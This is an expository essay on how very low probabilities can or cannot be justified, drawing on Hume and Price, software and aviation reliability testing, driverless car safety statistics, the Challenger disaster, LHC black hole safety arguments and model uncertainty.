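A long run of trials without the event is very strong evidence against high rates, but it hardly distinguishes between low ones. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of a million clean trials would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The chance would be 37% at a rate of one in a million and 99.9% at one in a billion, so the run favors the lower of these two rates by a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, or 1.4 bits. Someone who says "one in a billion" rather than "one in a million" after a million clean trials is therefore relying mostly on their prior. For instance, a log-uniform prior from 10⁻²⁰ to 1 would put the probability of the event on the next trial at about 1 in 32 million, compared with one in a million under Laplace's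 rule.

### Hume and Price on uniform experience

David Hume claimed much more for a record without exceptions. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, and held that "firm and unalterable experience" has established those laws. He called such experience a "proof", meaning an argument from experience that leaves no room for doubt. He argued that testimony could establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the miracle itself.

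Richard Price, Bayes's editor, replied in *Four Dissertations* (1767) that a finite run of observations can never amount to a proof, because it always leaves a calculable chance of an exception. With a flat prior, if the tide has come in n times without fail, the chance that it will do so the next m times is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a million tides, the next one has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but there is an even chance that at least one of the next million will fail.

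Roughly 100 billion people have died. If none came back to life, Laplace's rule gives the next person about a 1 in 100 billion chance of doing so, which is 37 bits below even odds. If a witness's report is 1,000 times more probable when a resurrection has happened than when it hasn't, it provides about 10 bits of evidence, so four independent reports would make the resurrection more likely than not. A defender of Hume could answer that biology also counts against resurrection, but that evidence comes from theory, not from the length of the record. Critics have also objected that experience is uniformly against resurrection only if every past report of one was false, which is the point in dispute.

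Hume also argued that actual witnesses to miracles have been unreliable and that people enjoy tales of wonder. This second argument doesn't depend on experience being a proof. In a letter to Price, Hume called his treatment of the controversy "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

### Lottery reports and miracle reports

Price also pointed out that we believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony. Any particular lottery result is extremely improbable before the draw, yet we believe a newspaper report of it. *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* describes how the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig uses a modern version of this argument against the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The post argues in reply that a miracle has a far lower prior than one in a million. A commenter adds that a lottery report and a miracle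 report would differ in strength as evidence even if the priors were equal.

Suppose a lottery has a million possible numbers, and a newspaper prints the right one 90% of the time. If 429783 won, there is a 90% chance that the newspaper prints it. If another number won, the newspaper has a 10% chance of making a mistake, but the mistake could produce any of about a million wrong numbers, so the chance that it prints 429783 is about 1 in 10 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about nine million, or 23 bits, which is enough to offset the low prior.

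Someone who falsely reports a miracle doesn't have to pick it from a million equally likely errors. A friend who likes pranks and knows our lottery number is in a similar position, because a false report would naturally name that number. The table gives all three claims a prior of one in a million, and assumes that the friend and the witness would certainly make the report if it were true:

| Report | Chance of this report if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report |
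|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper prints 429783 | 1 in 10 million | 9 million | 90% |
| A friend who likes pranks says we won | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A witness describes a miracle | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

On this reading, Hume's rule about testimony is right that we should compare the probability of the event with the probability that somebody would make this exact report falsely. The newspaper's report passes this test because printing 429783 by mistake is even less probable than 429783 winning. Hume was wrong to treat a record with no exceptions as if it made the event's probability practically zero.

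More witnesses strengthen the evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. Another commenter on the same post had been troubled by the "Miracle of the Sun", which many people in a crowd in Portugal reported seeing in 1917. The commenter then learned that three children had predicted a miracle beforehand. People who have gathered to see a miracle are more likely to report one whether or not it happens, and they influence one another, so we can't multiply their likelihood ratios.

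### How much one observation can provide

The newspaper provided 23 bits of evidence in a single report. A million clean trials provide less than that in favour of a probability of one in a billion over one in a million. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu argues that people encounter evidence as strong as the newspaper's in everyday life. Before a stranger introduces himself, the odds that he is called Mark Xu are at most one to a million. Once he gives that name, most people would bet at odds of 20 to 1 in favour that it is also on his driving licence. The likelihood ratio is then 20 million, or about 24 bits.

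Some readers thought this was a trick. One of them, Marcello Herreshoff, argued that it is much easier to make an improbable claim worth considering than to make it almost certain. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, checking driving licences can't make us more than 99.9% sure who someone is, so the probability of an impostor stays at one in a thousand or more. Even in Xu's example, there is about a 5% chance that the name is wrong.

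Another reader quoted the philosopher William MacAskill on the difference between an unlikely claim and a "fishy" one. Each possible order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we readily believe someone who shows us a jumbled deck. If the cards are in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that explanation isn't extremely improbable and would make the perfect order likely.

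A single observation can make a claim very improbable if we would almost certainly have seen something else had the claim been true. If an elephant were in a small, well-lit room, someone looking in would miss it less than once in a million times. Seeing no elephant in one glance therefore provides at least 20 bits of evidence against it, even without a record of previous visits. But if an aircraft has a fault that causes a crash once in a billion hours, almost all its flights will look the same as those of a sound aircraft, so each safe flight provides hardly any evidence against the fault.

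### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures of some systems to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. This requirement isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to an estimate cited by Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

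In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for a similar rate, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Engineers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

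They also considered whether engineers could save time by extrapolating. In one experiment, programmers removed the bugs from a program one at a time, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and have the system use the majority result, so that it fails only if two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, joint failures should happen about once in several billion hours. But if the programmers made similar mistakes and joint failures actually happen once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing none. When researchers tested 27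 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian methods. With a prior meant to represent ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t, much like Price's tides. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, we would need to have seen a billion already. If engineers want an even chance of a million hours without a failure but can test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe the program is that reliable before they start testing.

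That belief could come from experience with similar products, but there is seldom enough of it. Suppose a development method has met the required standard in all ten of its previous uses. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next program will fall short. A clean test also doesn't show that a program has no faults. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

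In the 1990s, British guidelines for nuclear power dealt with this by not allowing claims that safety-critical software had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed. Designers who wanted a lower overall probability of failure had to add separate safety systems.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, stress that they never proposed one limit for all software. Cheap computing now lets engineers simulate far more hours of operation, but the result depends on whether the simulation is realistic and detects every failure. They also recommend estimating the probability that a program has no faults, which resembles Haldane's remedy for general laws. With a 50% prior that the program is perfect, a million clean runs would reduce the chance of failure on the next run to about one in a trillion. But somebody would have to justify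 the 50% on grounds other than the test runs.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

Road deaths are much more common than one per billion hours, but they are still rare enough to make testing difficult. In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one for every 92 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support different claims with 95% confidence:

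| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

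By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, which is enough to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million of the company's miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

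Waymo has driven slightly fewer miles than the smallest figure for deaths in the table, which applies only if nobody dies. A single death would raise that figure to about 435 million miles. Showing a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, about 40 times what Waymo has driven.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This matters little for the 11 billion miles, in which we would expect about 100 deaths. But for an 80% improvement, the same formula gives only about 177 million miles, fewer than we would need even with a perfect record. So the billions of miles are a fair estimate for a small improvement, but the formula can't be used to estimate the miles needed for a large one.

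### Choosing the reference class

To use any record, we have to choose a reference class, the group of past cases that resemble the next one. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, about one in a million 100-mile drives in 2013 led to a death. For motorcycles, the rate was about 23 in a million. Both figures are accurate, but a motorcyclist who relied on the first would greatly underestimate the danger.

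In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Someone predicting the rate in a new city faces the same question of whether to use the overall reduction of 68% or the figure for whichever city seems most similar. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so these figures are little help in predicting their crash rate on country lanes.

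A narrower class usually resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer trials. Suppose a certain side effect has not occurred in three million doses of older vaccines or in 3,000 doses of a new one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in a million if we count the old doses, and one in a thousand if we count only the new ones. The lower figure is justified only if the new vaccine is like the old ones in every respect that could cause the side effect.

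A hierarchical prior, like the one for bags of marbles, would let us rely more on the broader class if many earlier vaccines had nearly identical rates of the side effect. For software, Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two systems are. They ask whether, and how closely, an automatic landing system resembles one that carries out the pilot's commands in flight.

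### When conditions change

Hume discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince had always seen water stay liquid, but only in a warm climate. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly and needed very strong testimony to change his mind, but admitted that the prince had no experience of water in cold countries. The rule of three would have given the prince a very low upper limit for the chance that water would freeze at home the next day, but no limit for the chance that it would freeze in Moscow.

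The change can also happen where the record was made. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, which engineers traced to a recent software update. Because any repair to a program can introduce a new fault, Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can trust a repair only after the program has run for a long time without the repair causing a failure. The same problem arises whenever a driverless car's software changes. The death rate for human drivers, used for comparison, also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

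If conditions stay the same for long periods and then change, a record can contain far fewer independent trials than it seems. In a comment on Xu's essay, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, warns against treating a year of excellent returns as strong evidence of a trader's skill. Markets often behave in one way for a long time, so a strategy that suits them one year may do no better than average the next. A year's roughly 250 trading days may therefore amount to only one or two independent tests of the strategy.

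### Records that only survivors can keep

If we choose a pilot because they are alive and have made 10,000 flights, their record can't include a crash that killed them, however dangerous flying is. The record therefore provides no evidence about the risk of such a crash, and it would be a mistake to apply the rule of three and conclude that fewer than 1 flight in 3,300 ends in one. To estimate the risk, we have to start with everyone who began flying and count those who died.

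The same problem affects the record of our own species. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the rule of three seems to put the chance of extinction below 1 in 100,000 per year. But if humans had gone extinct, nobody would be here to observe it, so we again have to decide how to treat our own existence as evidence. We can avoid much of this problem by using records that we could have read whatever they showed, such as the fossils of other species, the craters on the Moon, and stars that have survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays.

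## Earning a low probability from structure or theory

If an event has never occurred, that record alone supports a probability as low as one in a billion only after about three billion trials, and people have tried few things that often. They can still justify such a low probability by counting equally likely outcomes, by multiplying the probabilities of independent failures, or by combining physical theory with events that have been happening in space for billions of years. These methods can produce an extremely small probability from very little data, so we need to check the facts they rely on.

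### Known equal chances

Suppose a lottery sells a billion tickets and draws one winner, and Bob has one ticket. His chance of winning is one in a billion. As in Yudkowsky's lottery, we know this without watching billions of draws, because the machine is equally likely to draw any ticket.

There is surely more than a one-in-a-billion chance that we are wrong about the draw. This doesn't raise Bob's chance, as Scott Alexander explains in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Somebody may have rigged the draw, but we have no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. As far as we know, his chance is therefore one in a billion even if the draw is rigged.

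Errors that change the number of winners, however, can raise Bob's chance. Alexander imagines an organiser who decides that "everyone is a winner" and splits the jackpot a billion ways. If we count that as winning and give it even a one-in-a-million chance, Bob's chance rises to about one in a million. Information about Bob can also raise his chance. If he is married to the person who runs the draw, and we think there is a one-in-100,000 chance that she has rigged it for him, his chance is about 10,000 times that of an ordinary player.

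We can test a model of a lottery without waiting for jackpots. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends checking an estimate for a rare disaster against the smaller, more common ones that the same model predicts. In Yudkowsky's lottery, a ticket should match exactly three of the six balls about once in 157 draws. If some tickets matched three balls much more often than that, we could no longer trust the figure of one in 131 million for the jackpot.

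### Multiplying independent failures

Suppose a chemical plant has two safeguards against an explosion, and each fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail once in a million times. Engineers can get this figure from several thousand tests of each safeguard, while measuring it directly would take about three million tests of the pair.

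Now suppose that 1% of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables both, such as a power cut. This happens once in 100,000 times (1% of 1 in 1,000). Separate failures still coincide about once in a million times, so the total is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the original figure. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures. The table assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard:

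| Share of failures with a shared cause | Two safeguards all fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

A third safeguard makes an explosion a thousand times less likely if the safeguards' failures have no shared causes, but it reduces the risk by less than 10% if 1% of failures have a shared cause.

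The one-in-a-million figure therefore requires shared causes to account for well under 0.1% of failures. By the rule of three, even showing that they account for less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures of one safeguard during which the other still worked. At one failure per 1,000 uses, that takes three million uses, enough to test the pair directly. So multiplying saves testing only if engineers have another reason to expect independence, such as different designs and separate power supplies. If both safeguards failed together in the first 5,000 uses, we should doubt that they are independent, because the chance of this would be only about 0.5% if they were.

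Nuclear power provides a test of estimates that combine the failure rates of many parts. The Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed analysis of this kind, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years of operation. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more in that time would have been about 4%.

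The study had left out the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Such analyses also didn't cover the kind of errors operators made at Chernobyl. Of the three accidents, Benjamin and colleagues count only the one at Fukushima, where a tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup generators at once, as a known type of risk.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart just after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman investigated how likely such an accident had been. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years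 and expected to lose only one.

The records of similar rockets suggested a much higher risk. A range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, and each Shuttle used two such rockets as boosters. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate of one rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. For a vehicle with people aboard, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

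There was similar disagreement about the main engines. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, the equivalent of 500 missions for a single engine. Only three of the failures came in the second half of that time, so the engines were improving. Feynman still expected at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds, which alone meant a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine on each mission.

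If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, almost every flight should have gone smoothly. Instead, hot gas had repeatedly damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints. On one flight the damage was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Each joint had a second O-ring in case the first failed, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

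The Shuttle also had four identical computers, which compared their results. The comparison would reveal a broken computer, but not necessarily a mistake in the program, because all four ran the same one. The Shuttle carried a separate fifth computer for emergencies, and Feynman considered the software checks excellent. He was less impressed by the sensors. NASA kept using one unreliable type of temperature sensor for 18 months, until two failed at once and forced it to call off a launch.

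The 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last could not settle the disagreement between managers and engineers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% on the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight and almost 100% on the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in the managers' favour. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost *Challenger* and *Columbia* in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% on the engineers' estimate and about one in a million on the managers', which is nearly 19 bits of evidence for the engineers' estimate.

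Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues report that his result for the first flight was 1 in 12. They also estimate that the risk just before the *Challenger* accident was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the accidents revealed them. The figure of 1 in 12 may be too high, since at that risk there was only about a 12% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

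### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, was designed to smash protons together with a combined energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). Before it started in 2008, some critics feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that could swallow the Earth. Under general relativity, gravity between particles is far too weak to create one. But in some speculative theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity strong enough at the LHC's energies. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly by Hawking radiation, but no experiment has detected this radiation directly.

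CERN's safety group therefore also used an argument based on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly hit the Earth. A cosmic ray with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts produces a collision at least as energetic as the LHC's. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, multiplied the measured rate of such cosmic rays by the Earth's area and age to estimate that more than 3 × 10²² have hit the planet. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors. So cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has a larger surface.

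If natural and artificial collisions were equally dangerous, the rule of three would put the risk of one LHC programme destroying the Earth below 3 in 100,000. But the Earth's survival is biased evidence, because we would not be here to observe its destruction. Ord and colleagues report that the safety case for an earlier American collider overlooked this problem. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The survival of distant stars is better evidence, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays have carried out about 10³¹ LHC programmes across the visible universe.

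### Why slow black holes are different

A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so any black hole it makes continues forward at nearly the speed of light. In the LHC, two protons collide head-on and their momentum largely cancels. A few of the resulting black holes might therefore move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. If they didn't evaporate, they could stay in the planet and grow.

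Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined this difference. Electrical forces would slow a charged black hole even if it started out very fast. The Earth could stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop much heavier ones. But a fast neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity and hit roughly one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun couldn't stop it. The survival of ordinary planets and stars, however many cosmic rays have hit them, therefore provides almost no evidence about neutral black holes that stay where they form.

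Most black holes made in the LHC would start with a charge, because they would form from charged quarks. A dangerous one would have to lose its charge without evaporating. This is unlikely, because the usual explanation of how a black hole loses its charge relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If those principles are wrong, the black hole would probably keep its charge, and the survival of the Earth and Sun would count as evidence again. The mistake that removes one protection would probably leave the other in place, unlike in the chemical plant, where a shared cause made both safeguards fail together. Giddings and Mangano still couldn't rule out a mistake that affected only evaporation, so they looked for evidence about black holes that are stable and neutral.

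### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A white dwarf is the remnant of a star, with about the mass of the Sun packed into the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop many neutral black holes that would pass straight through the Sun. If cosmic rays make stable black holes, some should have become trapped in white dwarfs and destroyed those stars long ago. But astronomers still see very old white dwarfs.

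Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star. The answer depends on the number of dimensions, counting time as one:

| Dimensions | Minimum time to consume the Earth | Maximum time to consume a white dwarf |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years |
| 7 | 6–80 billion years | 80 million years |
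| 8 or more | about 100 billion years | the star may not stop the black hole |

With eight or more dimensions, the black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. With six, it could threaten the Earth fairly soon, but no white dwarf that had trapped one could have lasted a billion years. Giddings and Mangano also considered theories in which the extra dimensions are warped. In these, the danger depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong form to its familiar one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, the Earth is safe until the Sun dies, and if it is above about 1.5 nanometres, old white dwarfs should already have disappeared. These ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains.

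The argument also requires enough black holes to form and stop in the stars. Iron cosmic rays would produce far fewer black holes than protons would, because the energy of each iron nucleus is divided among 56 particles. Even if all the cosmic rays were iron, Giddings and Mangano found that a suitable white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. But strong magnetic fields make cosmic rays lose energy before they reach the surface, so the star must have a weak field as well as a large mass. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable stars, four of them at least about a billion years old. If astronomers had badly misjudged the masses or magnetic fields of these stars, the argument would be much weaker.

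Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs and could stop black holes that might escape a white dwarf. But because their magnetic fields are so strong, *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes them as "helpful but not definitive" for the argument. Giddings and Mangano found a partial solution in neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays could make neutral black holes in the ordinary star, and these would reach the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. Even if only 10% of the cosmic rays were protons, a typical pair should have produced enough black holes to destroy the neutron star. This evidence would be weaker if nearly all the cosmic rays were heavy nuclei.

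### Where the collider argument runs out

The same method doesn't automatically work for a more powerful collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, applied it to a proposed 100 TeV machine. They could rule out stable charged black holes, but they could rule out neutral ones only if gravity becomes strong at an energy below 7.3 TeV, because above that a white dwarf might not stop them. They called the remaining case a "loophole" that better data on cosmic rays could close, although they still regarded evaporation as inevitable. According to *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024), the LHC has found no sign of extra dimensions or microscopic black holes. Its searches have set lower limits close to 10 TeV on the energy at which gravity becomes strong, which narrows the loophole, at least in the models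 tested.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes at the LHC, but they didn't publish a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Cosmic rays alone can't support that figure. Even if natural cosmic-ray collisions counted as 10³¹ fair repeats of the LHC programme, the rule of three would give an upper limit of only 3 × 10⁻³¹. Any lower figure depends on confidence in the physics, and the chance of a mistake there may be far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

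## The chance that the argument or the person is wrong

When a calculation puts the probability of an event at 10⁻⁴⁰, a mistake in the calculation is usually far more likely than the event. The same is true when the figure comes from a person's feeling of certainty. To justify a very low probability, we have to estimate how often arguments and people are wrong, and how likely we would think the event if this argument or person were wrong.

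### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either the catastrophe happens and the argument is sound, or it happens and the argument is flawed. These possibilities exclude each other, so we add their probabilities. By the rule for conjunctions, each is a product, which gives

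P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X | A), and we have to estimate the rest. The chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), is often called model uncertainty.

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

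The next table uses an argument that gives X a probability of 10⁻²⁰ if it is sound:

| Probability of X if the argument is flawed | P(X) with a 1% chance of a flaw | P(X) with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹³ |

The 10⁻²⁰ has almost no effect on these results. We could replace it with 10⁻⁴⁰, or with a proof that X is impossible, and the table would stay the same. The possibility of a flaw sets a minimum for the probability, and that minimum depends as much on what we would believe without the argument as on how much we trust the argument.

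If an argument turned out to be worthless, we would usually go back to roughly what we believed before we heard it. When that is true, an argument with a 1% chance of being flawed can lower a probability by a factor of at most 100, which is between six and seven bits of evidence. But sometimes an argument's failure is evidence against its conclusion. If engineers spent a year trying to show that a bridge was safe and produced only a flawed proof, we should be more worried than before they started.

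The correction matters mainly for very low probabilities. Adding 0.001 percentage points barely changes a probability of 10% but doubles a probability of 0.001%.

### How often arguments are flawed

For a rough estimate of P(not A), Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the rate was about 6 in 100,000. Under one statistical model, it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors could be higher. But some retractions are for misconduct rather than mistakes, and the error rate could be lower in physics than in medicine.

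Ord and colleagues suggest making a more careful estimate by dividing an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and a calculation. The argument is sound only if the theory and model are adequate for the purpose and the calculation is correct. Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculation has a 99% chance of being correct. The argument then has about a 98% chance of being sound.

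All three parts have failed in practice:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.
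- **Calculation.** A standard search routine in the programming language Java contained a bug for nine years before anybody noticed. It appeared only in searches of very large lists.

Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, so they consider an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation reasonable. One safety analysis for an earlier collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The possibility of a flaw would then add more than the stated risk, unless the chance of a disaster if the argument was flawed was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

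A second argument for the same conclusion can justify a lower probability. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But two arguments can share a cause of failure, like the chemical plant's two safeguards. If two teams rely on the same faulty measurement, their arguments aren't independent, even if they do every calculation separately.

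### Inside and outside an argument

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If this were all he knew about the election, Alexander would be much less confident that the incumbent would win, because analysts get confused, programmers write bugs, and staff publish figures next to the wrong candidate's name more often than once in a billion times. The model's figure is the probability inside the argument, and the probability we should assign after allowing for such mistakes is the probability outside it.

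Suppose the model has a 1% chance of being worthless, and without it we would give each candidate a 50% chance of winning. The incumbent then has about a 1 in 200 chance of losing. If we know that incumbents in this kind of election win 90% of the time, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. Both figures are far above one in a billion, but the second is a fifth of the first because we knew more before seeing the model.

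The chance of a mistake in the model should raise our probability of a defeat, even if a mistake could just as easily have made the model's figure too high as too low. Lowering one in a billion to one in a trillion subtracts less than a billionth, while raising it to one half adds almost 50 percentage points. Alexander adds that we need strong information to move far from 50%, so anything that weakens the information should bring us back towards it. If someone hallucinated an angel who gave the incumbent the same 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, we wouldn't accept that figure just because it might equally well be too low.

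Alexander's most extreme example comes from an online discussion of creationism. Someone calculated that the parts of a living cell had one chance in 10^4,478,296 of coming together at random, and concluded that the odds were 10^4,478,296 to 1 that God created the cell. Alexander accepts that the arithmetic may be right. But the calculation covers only one way for a cell to form, with tens of thousands of proteins assembling by chance, while the conclusion is about every way it could form without God. Suppose there were a 1% chance that the calculation didn't apply, and that in that case we would consider an origin without God as likely as not. That origin would then have a probability of at least 1 in 200. In fact, the calculation almost certainly doesn't apply, because biologists don't think cells formed in a single random step.

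This correction doesn't change Bob's chance of winning the billion-ticket lottery, because it is one in a billion whether or not we are right about how the draw works. Both conditional probabilities in the formula are therefore the same. The election model gave a probability far from our starting estimate, so if the model were flawed, we would move back towards that estimate. The lottery calculation only divides the probability equally among the tickets, and we would divide it the same way if we were wrong about the draw.

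### Doubt needs reasons too

How much the possibility of error should raise a claim's probability depends on how likely the claim would be if the argument against it were flawed. A 1% chance that the argument is flawed must be multiplied by that probability, P(X | not A), so it doesn't give the claim a 1% chance of being true. If a detailed claim would have a probability of only 10⁻⁹ without the argument against it, the 1% chance of error sets a floor of only 10⁻¹¹.

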